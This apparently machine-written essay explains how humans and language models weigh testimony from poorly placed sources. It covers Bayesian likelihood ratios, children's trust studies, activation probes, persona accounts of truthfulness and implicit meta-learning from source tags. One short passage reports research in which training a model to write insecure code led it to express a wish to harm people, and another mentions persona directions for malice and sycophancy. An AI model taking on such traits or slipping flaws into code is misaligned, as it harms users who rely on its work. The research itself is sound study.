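# How language models weigh testimony from sources with limited vantage points

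## What it takes to weigh a witness's word

A language model is a program that learns to continue text. Most of the text it learns from is testimony, which means claims that readers get from someone's report instead of their own observation, such as those in news stories, memoirs, forum posts and lab reports. Each writer saw part of what they describe, and heard, inferred or made up the rest. A careful reader allows for that, and it helps to know how a reader should do so before asking whether language models do.

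*Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed* (Nurmsoo and Robinson, 2009) describes a children's game in which an experimenter puts one of two toy cats, one red and one blue, into a tunnel. Suppose one player looks through a window in the side and says the cat is red. Another reaches in through a curtain at the end, feels the cat and says it is blue. A third player, who has neither seen nor felt the cat, must decide which color it is. The player who felt the cat may be honest and clever, but cannot tell red from blue by touch. If the toys were instead two caterpillars, one hard and one soft, the player who felt the toy would have the advantage, even though neither player had changed.

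### Competence, sincerity and vantage point

Competence is the ability to get the answer right given a proper look, which may take good eyesight or the training to read an X-ray. Sincerity means that the source believes what it asserts. Vantage point is what the source was in a position to see, hear or learn. The player who felt the cat was competent and sincere and lacked only the vantage point.

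The evidence scholar David Schum drew a similar distinction for witnesses in general. Secular Frontier's *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* (2016) summarizes his scheme as veracity, objectivity and observational sensitivity. Veracity is the same as sincerity, meaning that the witness believes what they testified. The other two concern how the witness got from the event to the belief.

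Vantage point needs separate treatment because it depends on the particular claim as well as the person. Someone's eyesight and honesty carry over, more or less, from one topic to the next, so a track record is informative about them. ICAR's *Testimony*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, makes vantage point a precondition of being a witness, who must have been "in a position to see or hear something" about the event. Vantage point is also the usual reason for listening to someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discusses why anyone should take a speaker's word, given that speakers lie, err and express themselves badly. It describes trust as partly a matter of the hearer taking the speaker to be better placed to settle the question.

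### The arithmetic of a report

D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, a physicist's introduction to evidence in court, gives Bayes' rule in its odds form:

updated odds = likelihood ratio × initial odds

Odds are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its alternative, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. It is also the natural measure of source reliability. If it equals 1, the report should not change the listener's belief, however sure the speaker sounded.

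A listener weighing testimony has to use their own likelihood ratio. Suppose a forensic expert tells a jury that the findings are a thousand times more probable if the suspect wrote a certain letter than if a stranger did. Lund and Iyer (2022) argue in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* that a juror who multiplies their odds by a thousand, an approach that much of the forensic literature seems to support, is not using Bayesian reasoning. The thousand is the expert's ratio, and the juror has learned only that the expert reported it. The juror must ask how likely the expert was to say "a thousand" if the suspect wrote the letter, and how likely if not. A juror who knows little about how often such experts are wrong should change their odds by much less than a factor of a thousand.

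Now suppose the listener is unsure whether the witness saw anything. The witness had a clear view with probability v, whether the claim is true or false. With a clear view, the witness reports correctly with probability a, which combines competence and sincerity. Without one, the witness still asserts the claim with probability g, regardless of whether it is true.

If the claim is true, the report can come about because the witness saw the event and got it right, or because the witness saw nothing and asserted it regardless. If the claim is false, the witness either looked and got it wrong or, again, saw nothing and asserted it. Adding up the routes gives:

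P(report | true) = va + (1 − v)g

P(report | false) = v(1 − a) + (1 − v)g

The term (1 − v)g appears in both lines because it is the part of the report's probability that is the same either way. It moves the ratio toward 1. With a = 0.95 and g = 0.5, the numbers are as follows.

| Chance of a clear view (v) | P(report if true) | P(report if false) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the report, starting from 50% |
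|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 9.5 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 2.6 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.44 | 59% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |

The steepness at the top surprised me less than it might a lawyer.

A one-in-ten chance that the witness never looked is enough to halve the ratio, because a good observer makes so few errors that even a little guessing adds many by comparison. Skill does not make up for the missing view. At v = 0.2, a witness who never errs when looking (a = 1) has a ratio of only 1.5.

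It does help if a witness who saw nothing says nothing, because g is then 0 and the ratio returns to 19 at any value of v above zero. A listener can therefore tolerate a badly placed source who admits to not having seen. Psychologists call this trait calibration. *Developmental Shifts in the Use of Accuracy and Calibration* (2026) describes a calibrated informant as one who "knows when they do or do not know the answer".

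At the other extreme, a source with g = 1 asserts the claim unless they have looked and the claim appeared false. At v = 0.2, their assertion has a ratio of about 1.2, but their failure to assert the claim counts 19 to 1 against it, because it can only come from having looked. Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, build the same asymmetry into a model of political sources. A fully biased source says whatever suits its side, true or false, so its word carries no information. A partly biased source persuades most when it speaks against its own leaning. They also distinguish bias from unreliability, since a politician who has defended a series of failed policies will probably praise the party's successful policy too, and be right.

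A weak witness also limits what we can infer from the reported event. D'Agostini's example uses two boxes, one with only white balls and one with one white ball and twelve black. Drawing a white ball favors the first box by a factor of 13. If a collaborator instead draws the ball, throws a die, and reports the wrong color on a six, a report of "white" favors the first box by a factor of only 3.82. Even if the second box held no white balls, so that seeing one would prove it came from the first, the report would favor the first box by a factor of only 5, the ratio of true reports to false ones. By the same reasoning, a report from the witness with v = 0.2 can favor any conclusion that depends on it by a factor of at most 1.44, however decisive the event itself would be.

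The content of a report is also evidence about its source. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one reports as if by coin flip. That is the model above with a = 1 and g = 0.5. In both versions, an implausible claim lowers the listener's estimate of the source. If the witness with a one-in-five chance of a view asserts something the listener had thought 1% likely, the chance that the witness really saw it falls from 20% to about 3%. For a claim the listener had thought 99% likely, it rises to 32%. Collins and colleagues found that people do revise their view of a source this way. They also describe a rival model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, in which a source can be worse than a coin flip,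 so a used-car dealer's praise of one car may be a reason to buy the other. In such cases, a is below one half and the likelihood ratio is below 1.

### Why ten copies count once

Suppose ten newspapers print the eyewitness's report, nine of them by copying the first. A reader who multiplies ten ratios of 19 arrives at odds of about six trillion to one. The right answer is still 19. As D'Agostini sets out, ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis: once we fix whether the claim is true, learning of one report must not change the probability of the next. A newspaper that copies without checking prints the story whether it is true or false, so its copy has a ratio of 1. (An editor who checks first, and drops some false stories, adds a little.)

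The error matters most for weak reports. If a report has a ratio of 1.44, wrongly multiplying the ratios of ten copies gives 38, twice the ratio for a witness who certainly saw the event. A ratio of 38 would be correct for ten separate people who each had an independent one-in-five chance of seeing it.

Several independent reports of weaker evidence can count for more than one report of overwhelming evidence. D'Agostini supposes that human error and fabrication limit how far any one report can shift the odds to a factor of about a million, and says that even a hundred or a thousand is often generous. A finding that should shift the odds by a factor of ten billion therefore loses most of its force when one witness reports it. Ten independent findings worth a factor of 10 each lose little when reported separately, and their combined factor is still nearly ten billion.

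Not every link between witnesses calls for a discount, though. Ten people might stand in the same bank of fog, so that either all of them saw the event or none did. The chance of a view is again one in five, and if they saw nothing, they guess separately. If all ten then agree that the event happened, the combined ratio is about 154, well above 38, because ten separate guesses seldom agree and unanimity therefore suggests that the fog had lifted. Collins and colleagues mention a related result from Bovens and Hartmann, that evidence from independent sources is not always more compelling. The discount applies when witnesses share a report or a single piece of evidence, but the number of witnesses doesn't show which kind of link they have.

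### True sentences that mislead

A reporter can also mislead without writing anything false. Suppose a remedy helps either 80% of patients or only 20%, and a reporter truthfully writes that a patient took it and recovered. If the reporter picked the patient at random, the sentence favors the 80% rate over the 20% rate by 4 to 1. If the reporter went through ten patients looking for a recovery to write about, the same sentence favors the 80% rate by only 1.12 to 1, because the reporter was almost certain to find a recovery at the higher rate and had an 89% chance of finding one at the lower rate.

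D'Agostini's general principle is that beliefs should respond both to facts and to how someone acquired them. A reporter can mislead by selecting which true facts to include, and a fact-checker who tests each sentence separately won't catch this. The reader has to estimate how the reporter chose those facts without seeing the choice being made. Even children can take omissions into account. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026) recount experiments in which a teacher demonstrated only one function of a toy that had several, as if there were no others. Six- and seven-year-olds who knew the toy rated the teacher lower. They could do so because they already knew what the teacher had left out, which readers seldom know about a report.

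### How children choose whom to trust

Children depend on testimony more than adults do, and psychologists have spent two decades testing how they decide whom to believe. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020), in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children’s selective trust*, pooled 51 studies of three- to six-year-olds and found a medium-to-large preference for knowledgeable informants. Vantage point can matter more than a good record. According to the review *Rethinking conformity and imitation*, children tend to side with an informant who could see, even when one who could not see is more reliable.

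Nurmsoo and Robinson used the tunnel game to ask whether children also excuse errors that come from a poor view. A monkey puppet named the wrong toy three times in a row. For 35 of the 67 children, the puppet had the wrong kind of access, such as feeling a toy that could be identified only by color. For the other 32, it had the right kind and was still wrong. Then the child guessed without useful access, and the puppet, now properly informed, contradicted the guess. In the first group, 25 children took the puppet's word on both trials, compared with 11 in the second group, which as a whole behaved as if it were ignoring the puppet and guessing. By the arithmetic above, the first group was right, because errors made at v = 0 carry no information about a.

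Children don't apply this skill consistently. In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, a speaker misnamed familiar objects while wearing a blindfold. Children understood why the speaker had made the mistakes, but still held them against the speaker once the blindfold was off. Nurmsoo and Robinson suggest that children may be stricter about words than about the location of one toy because they will use the words again, or that the naming task lacks the social cues that prompt children to think about what a speaker knows.

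Accounting for dependence between sources is harder still. Gelpí, Otsubo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, had four- and five-year-olds work out which of two jars some toys came from. A majority of informants favored one jar, after either each seeing a different toy or all seeing the same one. The children followed the majority equally often either way. When the researchers showed them the evidence directly, their choices fitted a Bayesian model, so the hard part seems to be reconstructing what the informants had seen.

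Adults do better, but not reliably. Gelpí and colleagues cite an experiment by Amy Whalen and colleagues in which adults preferred a majority whose members had separate evidence and, correctly, showed no preference for a majority whose members shared a single piece of evidence. According to the review *Majority rules*, however, Whalen's results show that people discounted the shared evidence by less than they should have. The review also describes a study in which newspaper articles citing different experts were no more persuasive than articles that all cited the same expert. It is therefore useful to compare language models with human readers, but human judgments are a poor standard of correctness.

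### Where a model could keep track of a source

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives a large body of text and predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state after training without being given a document. Testimony can therefore reach a model through a training text, where it changes the weights, or through a prompt, where it affects only the current answer.

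As a model processes a text, it computes numbers called activations, which researchers can record. Suppose they want to know whether a model keeps track of who saw the cat. They write thousands of short stories. In half of them Anna looks and Ben feels, and in the other half they swap roles. The researchers record the activations at the end of each story and train a probe, a simple classifier, to identify who looked from those numbers. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the activations contain that information, or at least something correlated with it, such as which name was nearest the word "window". Careful experimenters vary the wording to rule out such correlations.

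Even a clean result doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe can read. To test this, researchers use causal interventions. They run the model on a story in which Anna looked, save some of the activations, and insert them while the model processes a story in which Ben looked. If the model now answers with the color Anna reported for the cat, those activations help decide the answer. If the answer doesn't change, the model may rely on other activations, or may ignore who looked.

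Representing a source and acting on that representation are thus separate abilities. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six language models the records of two river forecasters in an invented village, one right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. All six models favored the better forecaster on new river forecasts. Five extended that trust to the forecaster's claims about hidden natural causes, such as the cause of a summer fever, but extended almost none of it to claims about spirits. The models were shown the record each time, but its effect on their answers depended on the subject. Guan also cites earlier work that distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from failing to use a correct judgment of it. The two failures can produce the same wrong answer but need different fixes.

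An experiment on weighing testimony may test whether the model represents the source, whether the source changes the model's answer, or whether the source changes what the model learns. A model that passes the first two tests may still fail the third. For example, it could discount a tabloid's story when the prompt names the tabloid, yet internalize the tabloid's articles after fine-tuning on a thousand of them, meaning that it treats their content as true when it later answers related questions. Fine-tuning moves the weights toward predicting the tabloid's words, whether the model learns that the reported events happened or only that the tabloid is likely to say they did.

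## Why predicting text rewards a model of the author

Pretraining reduces a model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The model gets no labels for who wrote a text or whether it is true. But authors disagree, so a model can predict a document better if it can tell what kind of author wrote it.

### A corpus with two kinds of author

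Suppose a corpus contains many articles on bats. A quarter of the authors are accurate about bats' eyesight, and when they mention it, they write "can see" 95% of the time. The rest believe the myth that bats are blind, and write "can see" only 10% of the time. A model that went by overall frequency would give "can see" a probability of 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 31%.

Now suppose an article opens with a bat's Latin name, as 24% of the accurate authors' articles do and 2% of the others'. This cue has a likelihood ratio of 12, so it raises the odds of an accurate author from 1/3 to 4, a probability of 80%. The prediction is an average over the two kinds of author, weighted by how probable each kind now is:

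P(claim | cues) = P(accurate | cues) × P(claim | accurate) + P(mistaken | cues) × P(claim | mistaken)

With the Latin name, the probability is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 78%. Opening with "everyone knows" lowers it, because 5% of the accurate authors' articles open that way, compared with 20% of the others'.

| Opening of the article | Odds of an accurate author | Chance of an accurate author | Chance of "can see" |
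|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet read | 1/3 | 25% | 31% |
| Latin name | 4 | 80% | 78% |
| "Everyone knows" | 1/12 | 8% | 17% |
| Both | 1 | 50% | 53% |

(The last row assumes that the two cues are independent for a given kind of author.)

An article's claims are also evidence about its author. If an article whose opening reveals nothing about the author states that bats are blind, the chance that the author is accurate falls from 25% to about 2%. The model should then assign a higher probability to other popular mistakes, such as the claim that bats get tangled in people's hair.

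Training favors this inference because it lowers the loss. Predicting the eyesight claim from overall frequency gives an average loss of 0.90 bits, compared with 0.42 when the author's kind is fully known. Real cues achieve part of this reduction. A single running estimate of the author lets a model use any of these cues to predict any of the claims. The model could get some of the same benefit by memorizing that "blind" tends to follow "everyone knows", but it would have to learn a separate link for every pairing of a cue with a claim.

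Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) give the general argument in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. A model minimizes expected loss only when its prediction after each context matches the true probability of what comes next. If every document comes from one of several sources, that probability is a weighted average like the one above. They also trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from artificial sources. At each position, the loss converged to the value they had calculated for an ideal reader. The argument covers any architecture, but only for text like the training corpus, and it doesn't establish how close a real model comes to the minimum.

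### Language models as models of agents

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) claimed that language models trained on human writing sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations then shape what the models write.

His demonstration uses an invented encyclopedia with three kinds of author in equal numbers. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has a single, unidentified author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author's kind with 98% accuracy. When he started the network from the average activations for one kind of author, 89% of what it wrote fitted that kind. The encyclopedia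 as a whole contradicts itself, so the network had no consistent set of beliefs to learn, but it could still keep to one author's beliefs within an article.

For natural text, Andreas draws mostly on other experiments. In one, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings, and found that a single number in its activations predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favorable. Fixing that number at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

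Belinda Li, Andreas and colleagues probed language models' representations of text-adventure games and simple laboratory procedures. The probes recovered the properties and relations of objects with up to 97% accuracy, including facts that the text implied but never stated. In the games, they also separated facts that the text had not yet specified from facts it had ruled out. A reader of testimony needs that distinction to tell a witness who has not opened a chest from one who found it empty. The representations also affected the model's output. After the researchers edited a beaker's representation to make it empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out.

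Andreas presents this as evidence that models represent beliefs. But these texts recount what one person observes and does, so the person's beliefs mostly coincide with the state of the world, and the probes could be detecting either. Separating the two requires stories in which a character misses something, and Andreas gives one informal example. When a prompt described Pat as a physicist watching a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum, GPT-3 had Pat correctly predict that they would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that this was wrong.

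TruthfulQA, by Stephanie Lin and colleagues, is a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A prompt attributing the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised the model's share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained any information about the test questions, so the model's answers depended on who seemed to be answering as well as on what it had learned.

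### Truthfulness as a trait of groups of authors

No author is right about everything, and one who is accurate about bats may never mention vaccines. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) asked how a model could learn a general notion of truth from text by such authors. They proposed that truthful authors resemble one another, for example by writing formally or agreeing on certain facts. The model can then group these authors into what the paper calls a persona, and predict that a member will be right about a new topic.

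They tested this on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model from 2023. A probe read Alpaca's activations on a TruthfulQA question before the model answered, and predicted whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was about 65%, slightly better than chance. Next they fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to four fifths of the questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% as scored by an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% as scored by humans. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the automatic judge's score to 10%. The same amount of ordinary question-and-answer training gave no improvement.

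The test may explain part of these gains. Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on falsehoods lowered it to 31%. The evidence that untruthfulness spreads between topics is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

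Their arithmetic experiment is better evidence about the cause, because they controlled the corpus. Each equation names its author, and each invented operator has a true meaning and a false one, so applying it to 3 and 2 might give 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). In one corpus, some authors nearly always use the true meanings and others nearly always use the false ones. In another, each author is right about some operators and wrong about others, with little overlap between authors. They trained a small transformer on each corpus, then had it predict how an author who had been right about three operators would use a fourth. The model trained on the first corpus predicted true answers, while the model trained on the second tended to predict false ones, because the most similar author it had seen was wrong about that operator.

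Witnesses with limited vantage points are more like the authors in that second corpus, since each is right about what they could see. A persona captures traits that stay the same across an author's topics, such as competence or sincerity, but it is much less useful for working out that an honest, capable author wasn't present for the events they describe.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

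Both papers are based on models far weaker than today's, but the agent-model account has held up well and become more specific. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend it to AI assistants. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They use this to explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips flaws into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training examples are evidence about the assistant's character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the account explains.

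In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice and sycophancy. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, usable directions formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished chat model. This supports the claim that characters come from pretraining, although the four traits studied concerned conduct and tone, not what an author knew.

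Joshi and colleagues' account of truthfulness needs more revision. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found that truthful authors need not share a style. It is enough that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. In their artificial corpus, each sequence makes two claims, both correct with probability ρ and otherwise both random. If the number of possible answers is very large, inferring from the first claim which kind of sequence this is reduces the loss on the second by

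H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is largest, at one bit, when half the sequences are true. Small transformers memorized the facts first and much later developed activations that separated true sequences from false ones. As expected, Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, gave the correct answer about 4.5 times more probability after two true sentences than after two false ones.

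Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a corpus of news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But this label means that the article presents the event as not having happened, so the finding may show that denials cluster, not that errors do.

Adopting a persona also changes less inside the model than the 2023 hypothesis might suggest. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures such as Darwin. They used a truth probe, scaled so that typical false statements score 0 and true ones score 1. Errors that the figure would have believed rose by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14% of the time when challenged. More intensive character training moved the score by 0.12 and raised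 the defense rate to 62%, so how well a model separates playing an author from accepting the author's claims depends on the training. Joshi and colleagues had seen a hint of this separation in their arithmetic models, where probes could recover both the true and the false answer whichever author the equation named.

Truth also doesn't seem to be a single trait. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes later findings that models represent truth along several directions, some general and some specific to a domain. The whole account fits pretrained models best. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), training a model to be an assistant removes much of its flexibility to adopt whichever personality suits the context.

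### Predicting an error is different from correcting it

A model with perfect knowledge of bats would still minimize its loss by giving "can see" a probability of 17% after "everyone knows". If it gave 95%, training would push it back down. Knowledge of bats lowers the loss only where it helps to predict what somebody wrote. In the experiments that Andreas describes, larger models gave more false answers to TruthfulQA under an ordinary prompt, as one would expect if they were better at predicting popular mistakes. (Later work cited by Joshi and colleagues found that the trend reverses at still larger sizes.)

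Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) go further in *Are Language Models Rational?*, arguing that a merely pretrained model has no beliefs, because its internal states succeed or fail by how well they capture the training data. By that standard, a false picture of the world would succeed if it was simpler and predicted the text better. Fine-tuning can add truth as a standard, they argue, if human raters reward truthful answers. This helps only where the raters' judgments are more accurate than the training text.

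### When every author makes the same mistake

Suppose both kinds of author in the bat example wrote "can see" only 10% of the time, perhaps because they all relied on one bad handbook. A Latin name would still raise the chance of the first kind of author to 80%, but the prediction would be 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.10, which is still 10%. No cue would lead to the right answer, however well the model identified the author. The same happens when no author had the vantage point to check, which is possible even if the corpus contains millions of documents on the subject.

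The transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained illustrate why a model needs some false examples to learn to separate true from false. With all their weights free to change, they learned the distinction even when 99.9% of sequences were true, but not when all were. In that corpus, the "true" answer for each subject is the most frequent one, so an error that everyone repeated would count as true.

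Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, ran the closest test of whether training filters out a shared error because it fits badly with everything else. He trained transformers on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. He measured the correct solution's share of the probability, compared with every wrong solution his error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. When the errors for each type of problem all followed one consistent false rule, it gave 49%, so it did not favor the correct solution. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast.

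When correct and false solutions were unequal in number, the model favored the more common kind. It preferred consistent false solutions in 72% of comparisons when they made up 60% of the corpus, and in 90% when they made up 80%. The truth did somewhat better against one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. He also withdrew his earlier claim that models prefer truth because it takes less information to store, after his own controls failed to support it. These are small models trained on narrow problems, and a larger model might detect that a false rule conflicts with other things it has learned. But half of the solutions in the main test were correct, which gave the model far more correct evidence than it would get if all its sources shared a blind spot.

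A few dissenting authors would supply the missing contrast, though they might not change the default answer. If 1% of the bat authors were accurate and the other figures from the original example stayed the same, a Latin name would raise the chance that the author was accurate to only 11%. To reach even odds, the model would need a cue 99 times as common among the accurate authors as among the rest.

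## How a source's record changes what a model learns from it

A model can learn which kinds of author tend to be right and use that to predict what each will write next. Whether it also learns more from the authors who have been right is a separate question. If it does, a new claim from a source with a good record should affect its later answers more than the same claim from a source with a bad one. Researchers call this implicit meta-learning. Ordinary training changes how strongly the model learns from later texts of a given kind, without the added procedure that other forms of meta-learning use to improve how a model learns.

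### Two random strings as sources

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) used sources that a model could have no prior information about. Each source was a tag of six random characters. Each claim was a definition linking an alias to a famous person. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is the alias.

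Other training examples paired questions about the aliases with answers, such as what xyz did (queen). The answers always matched the definitions that carried one tag, which I will call the reliable tag, and never matched those that carried the other, unreliable tag. For example, if the unreliable tag accompanied a definition of abc as Socrates, the answers about abc described someone else, perhaps a person who had lived in the United Kingdom. Definitions and questions never appeared in the same example, so the model had to connect them through its weights.

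The 4,000 people were the most-read men and women in a database of notable figures. Each was the subject of six questions, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. The researchers replaced most dates with a decade or century, because an exact birthday could identify a person without any definition. They then fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, in two stages.

| Stage | Tag | People | Questions in training | Do the answers fit the definition? |
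|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | 1,000 | Five each | Always |
| 1 | Unreliable | 1,000 | Five each | Never |
| 2 | Reliable | 320 | None | Yes, in the final test |
| 2 | Unreliable | 320 | None | Yes, in the final test |
| 2 | New | 320 | None | Yes, in the final test |

(The other 1,040 people served as comparison groups without definitions.)

After stage 1, the model did better on each person's sixth question when it had seen a reliable definition than when it had seen none. It did slightly worse with an unreliable definition than with none, so it had learned some of the falsehoods even though five answers contradicted each one.

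Stage 2 contained only definitions of new aliases, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The model learned to predict all the definitions about equally well, but it internalized the reliably tagged ones more, answering more questions correctly about the people whose aliases were defined with the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it held over 20 runs, each with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people.

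### How far the record reaches

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how often the reliable tag was right in stage 1, and made the unreliable tag wrong equally often. The tags made no difference when both were right half the time, and their effect grew as they became more informative. At 95%, the model internalized the reliable tag's occasional false definitions more than the unreliable tag's occasional true ones. A careful reader would not do this, because a source that is right 95% of the time starts with odds of only 19 to 1 in its favor, and five trustworthy answers about xyz that cannot be true of Cleopatra should settle that xyz is someone else.

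One result fits the account poorly. Besides asking questions about people's lives, the researchers asked the model for the name behind each alias. The gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was larger on this test, but the model did best on definitions with a tag it had never seen before stage 2. If a good record gave a source extra weight, the model should have done better with the reliable tag than with the new one. Perhaps stage 1 mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, but that would not explain why it did worse with the reliable tag than with the new one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no explanation either. When they trained on both stages' data together, the model did best with the reliable tag, so the result may depend on the order of training.

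On the name test, the effect appeared only when both the tag and the alias came before the person's name. The alias has to come first because the test goes from alias to name, and a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A" (the reversal curse). The tag probably has to come first because these models process text from left to right. A tag at the end cannot influence how the model predicts the name, so it has little effect on what the model learns from the name. By that logic, a byline at the foot of an article should affect learning less than one at the top.

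The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with size, although larger models also have more of the knowledge about the famous people that the task requires. It appeared in three other families of language model and, more weakly, in a small transformer trained from scratch on number puzzles. It also appeared in an image classifier trained on grids of handwritten digits, with a pattern of pixels as the tag, so it is not specific to one model or to language.

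### How ordinary training could produce it

The explanation with the most support is gradient alignment. A gradient records how a small change in each weight would change the loss on an example. Let g_D be the gradient on a definition and g_Q the gradient on a question about the same alias. In plain gradient descent with step size η, one training step on the definition changes the weights by −η g_D. The loss on the question then changes by approximately

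ΔL_Q ≈ −η (g_D · g_Q)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive, and learning the definition also makes the right answer more probable. If the product is zero, the model can memorize the definition with almost no effect on its answer.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment for the stage 2 people in a model trained only on stage 1. The gradients of definitions and questions were more similar when the definition carried the reliable tag. The tag's record in stage 1 had therefore already changed the effect that training on a stage 2 definition would have.

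It is less certain why stage 1 leads to such weights. The researchers draw on work by Smith and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that training on small random batches favors weights at which different batches produce similar gradients. Aligning the gradients of reliable definitions with those of their questions does little harm to the training loss, whereas doing so for unreliable definitions would make the model's answers worse. The pressure toward alignment should weaken as batches grow. Implicit meta-learning did weaken with larger batches, and it effectively disappeared when a batch held nearly the whole training set. But large batches also made the model worse at the task overall, so this test can't isolate the cause.

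Selective retrieval is a different explanation, in which the effect arises when the model answers. The model might store definitions slightly differently depending on which of the two tags they carry, and learn in stage 1 to retrieve only those with the reliable tag. It would then store new definitions like earlier ones with the same tag, and still retrieve only those with the reliable tag.

If the model recalls the tag when it answers a question about xyz, its activations might show which tag had defined xyz. A linear probe trained to identify the tag did no better than chance in the standard word order (tag, alias, name), and it couldn't detect whether the alias had been defined at all. The probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag. Since the standard order still produced implicit meta-learning, the model probably doesn't need to recall the tag to answer. But a linear probe can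 miss information stored in a more complicated form, and the researchers still find it plausible that the model retrieves reliable definitions and gets only noise for the rest. They can't explain why the probe wouldn't detect that noise.

The probe result matters for testimony because a source's record may affect how deeply a model learns a claim without leaving a readable label on the claim. In that case, the model could not easily revise what it learned from a newspaper after discovering that the newspaper had made things up.

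One could also say that the tags come to mean "is" and "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried those words as tags, without stage 1. The model linked aliases to names better after "is", but "is" gave no advantage on questions about attributes such as the country where the person lived. Knowing what a denial means was apparently not enough to keep the denied content from affecting those answers. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) proposes that the model infers the source's reliability as the best explanation of its training data. This proposal is about what the model learns, so it is compatible with gradient alignment, which describes how the model learns it.

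### Newspapers with a record

Named sources can acquire a record in the same way. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training set also included descriptions with no source, each of which agreed with one outlet. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

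| Share of unsourced descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model clearly learned which outlet to follow. It is harder to tell whether it gave that outlet the right weight, because a model that leaned only slightly toward TechNews on each question could still give the TechNews answer nearly every time. The task also tested only recall of what the chatbot did. When the researchers asked the model to behave the way the more reliable outlet described, the early results were inconclusive.

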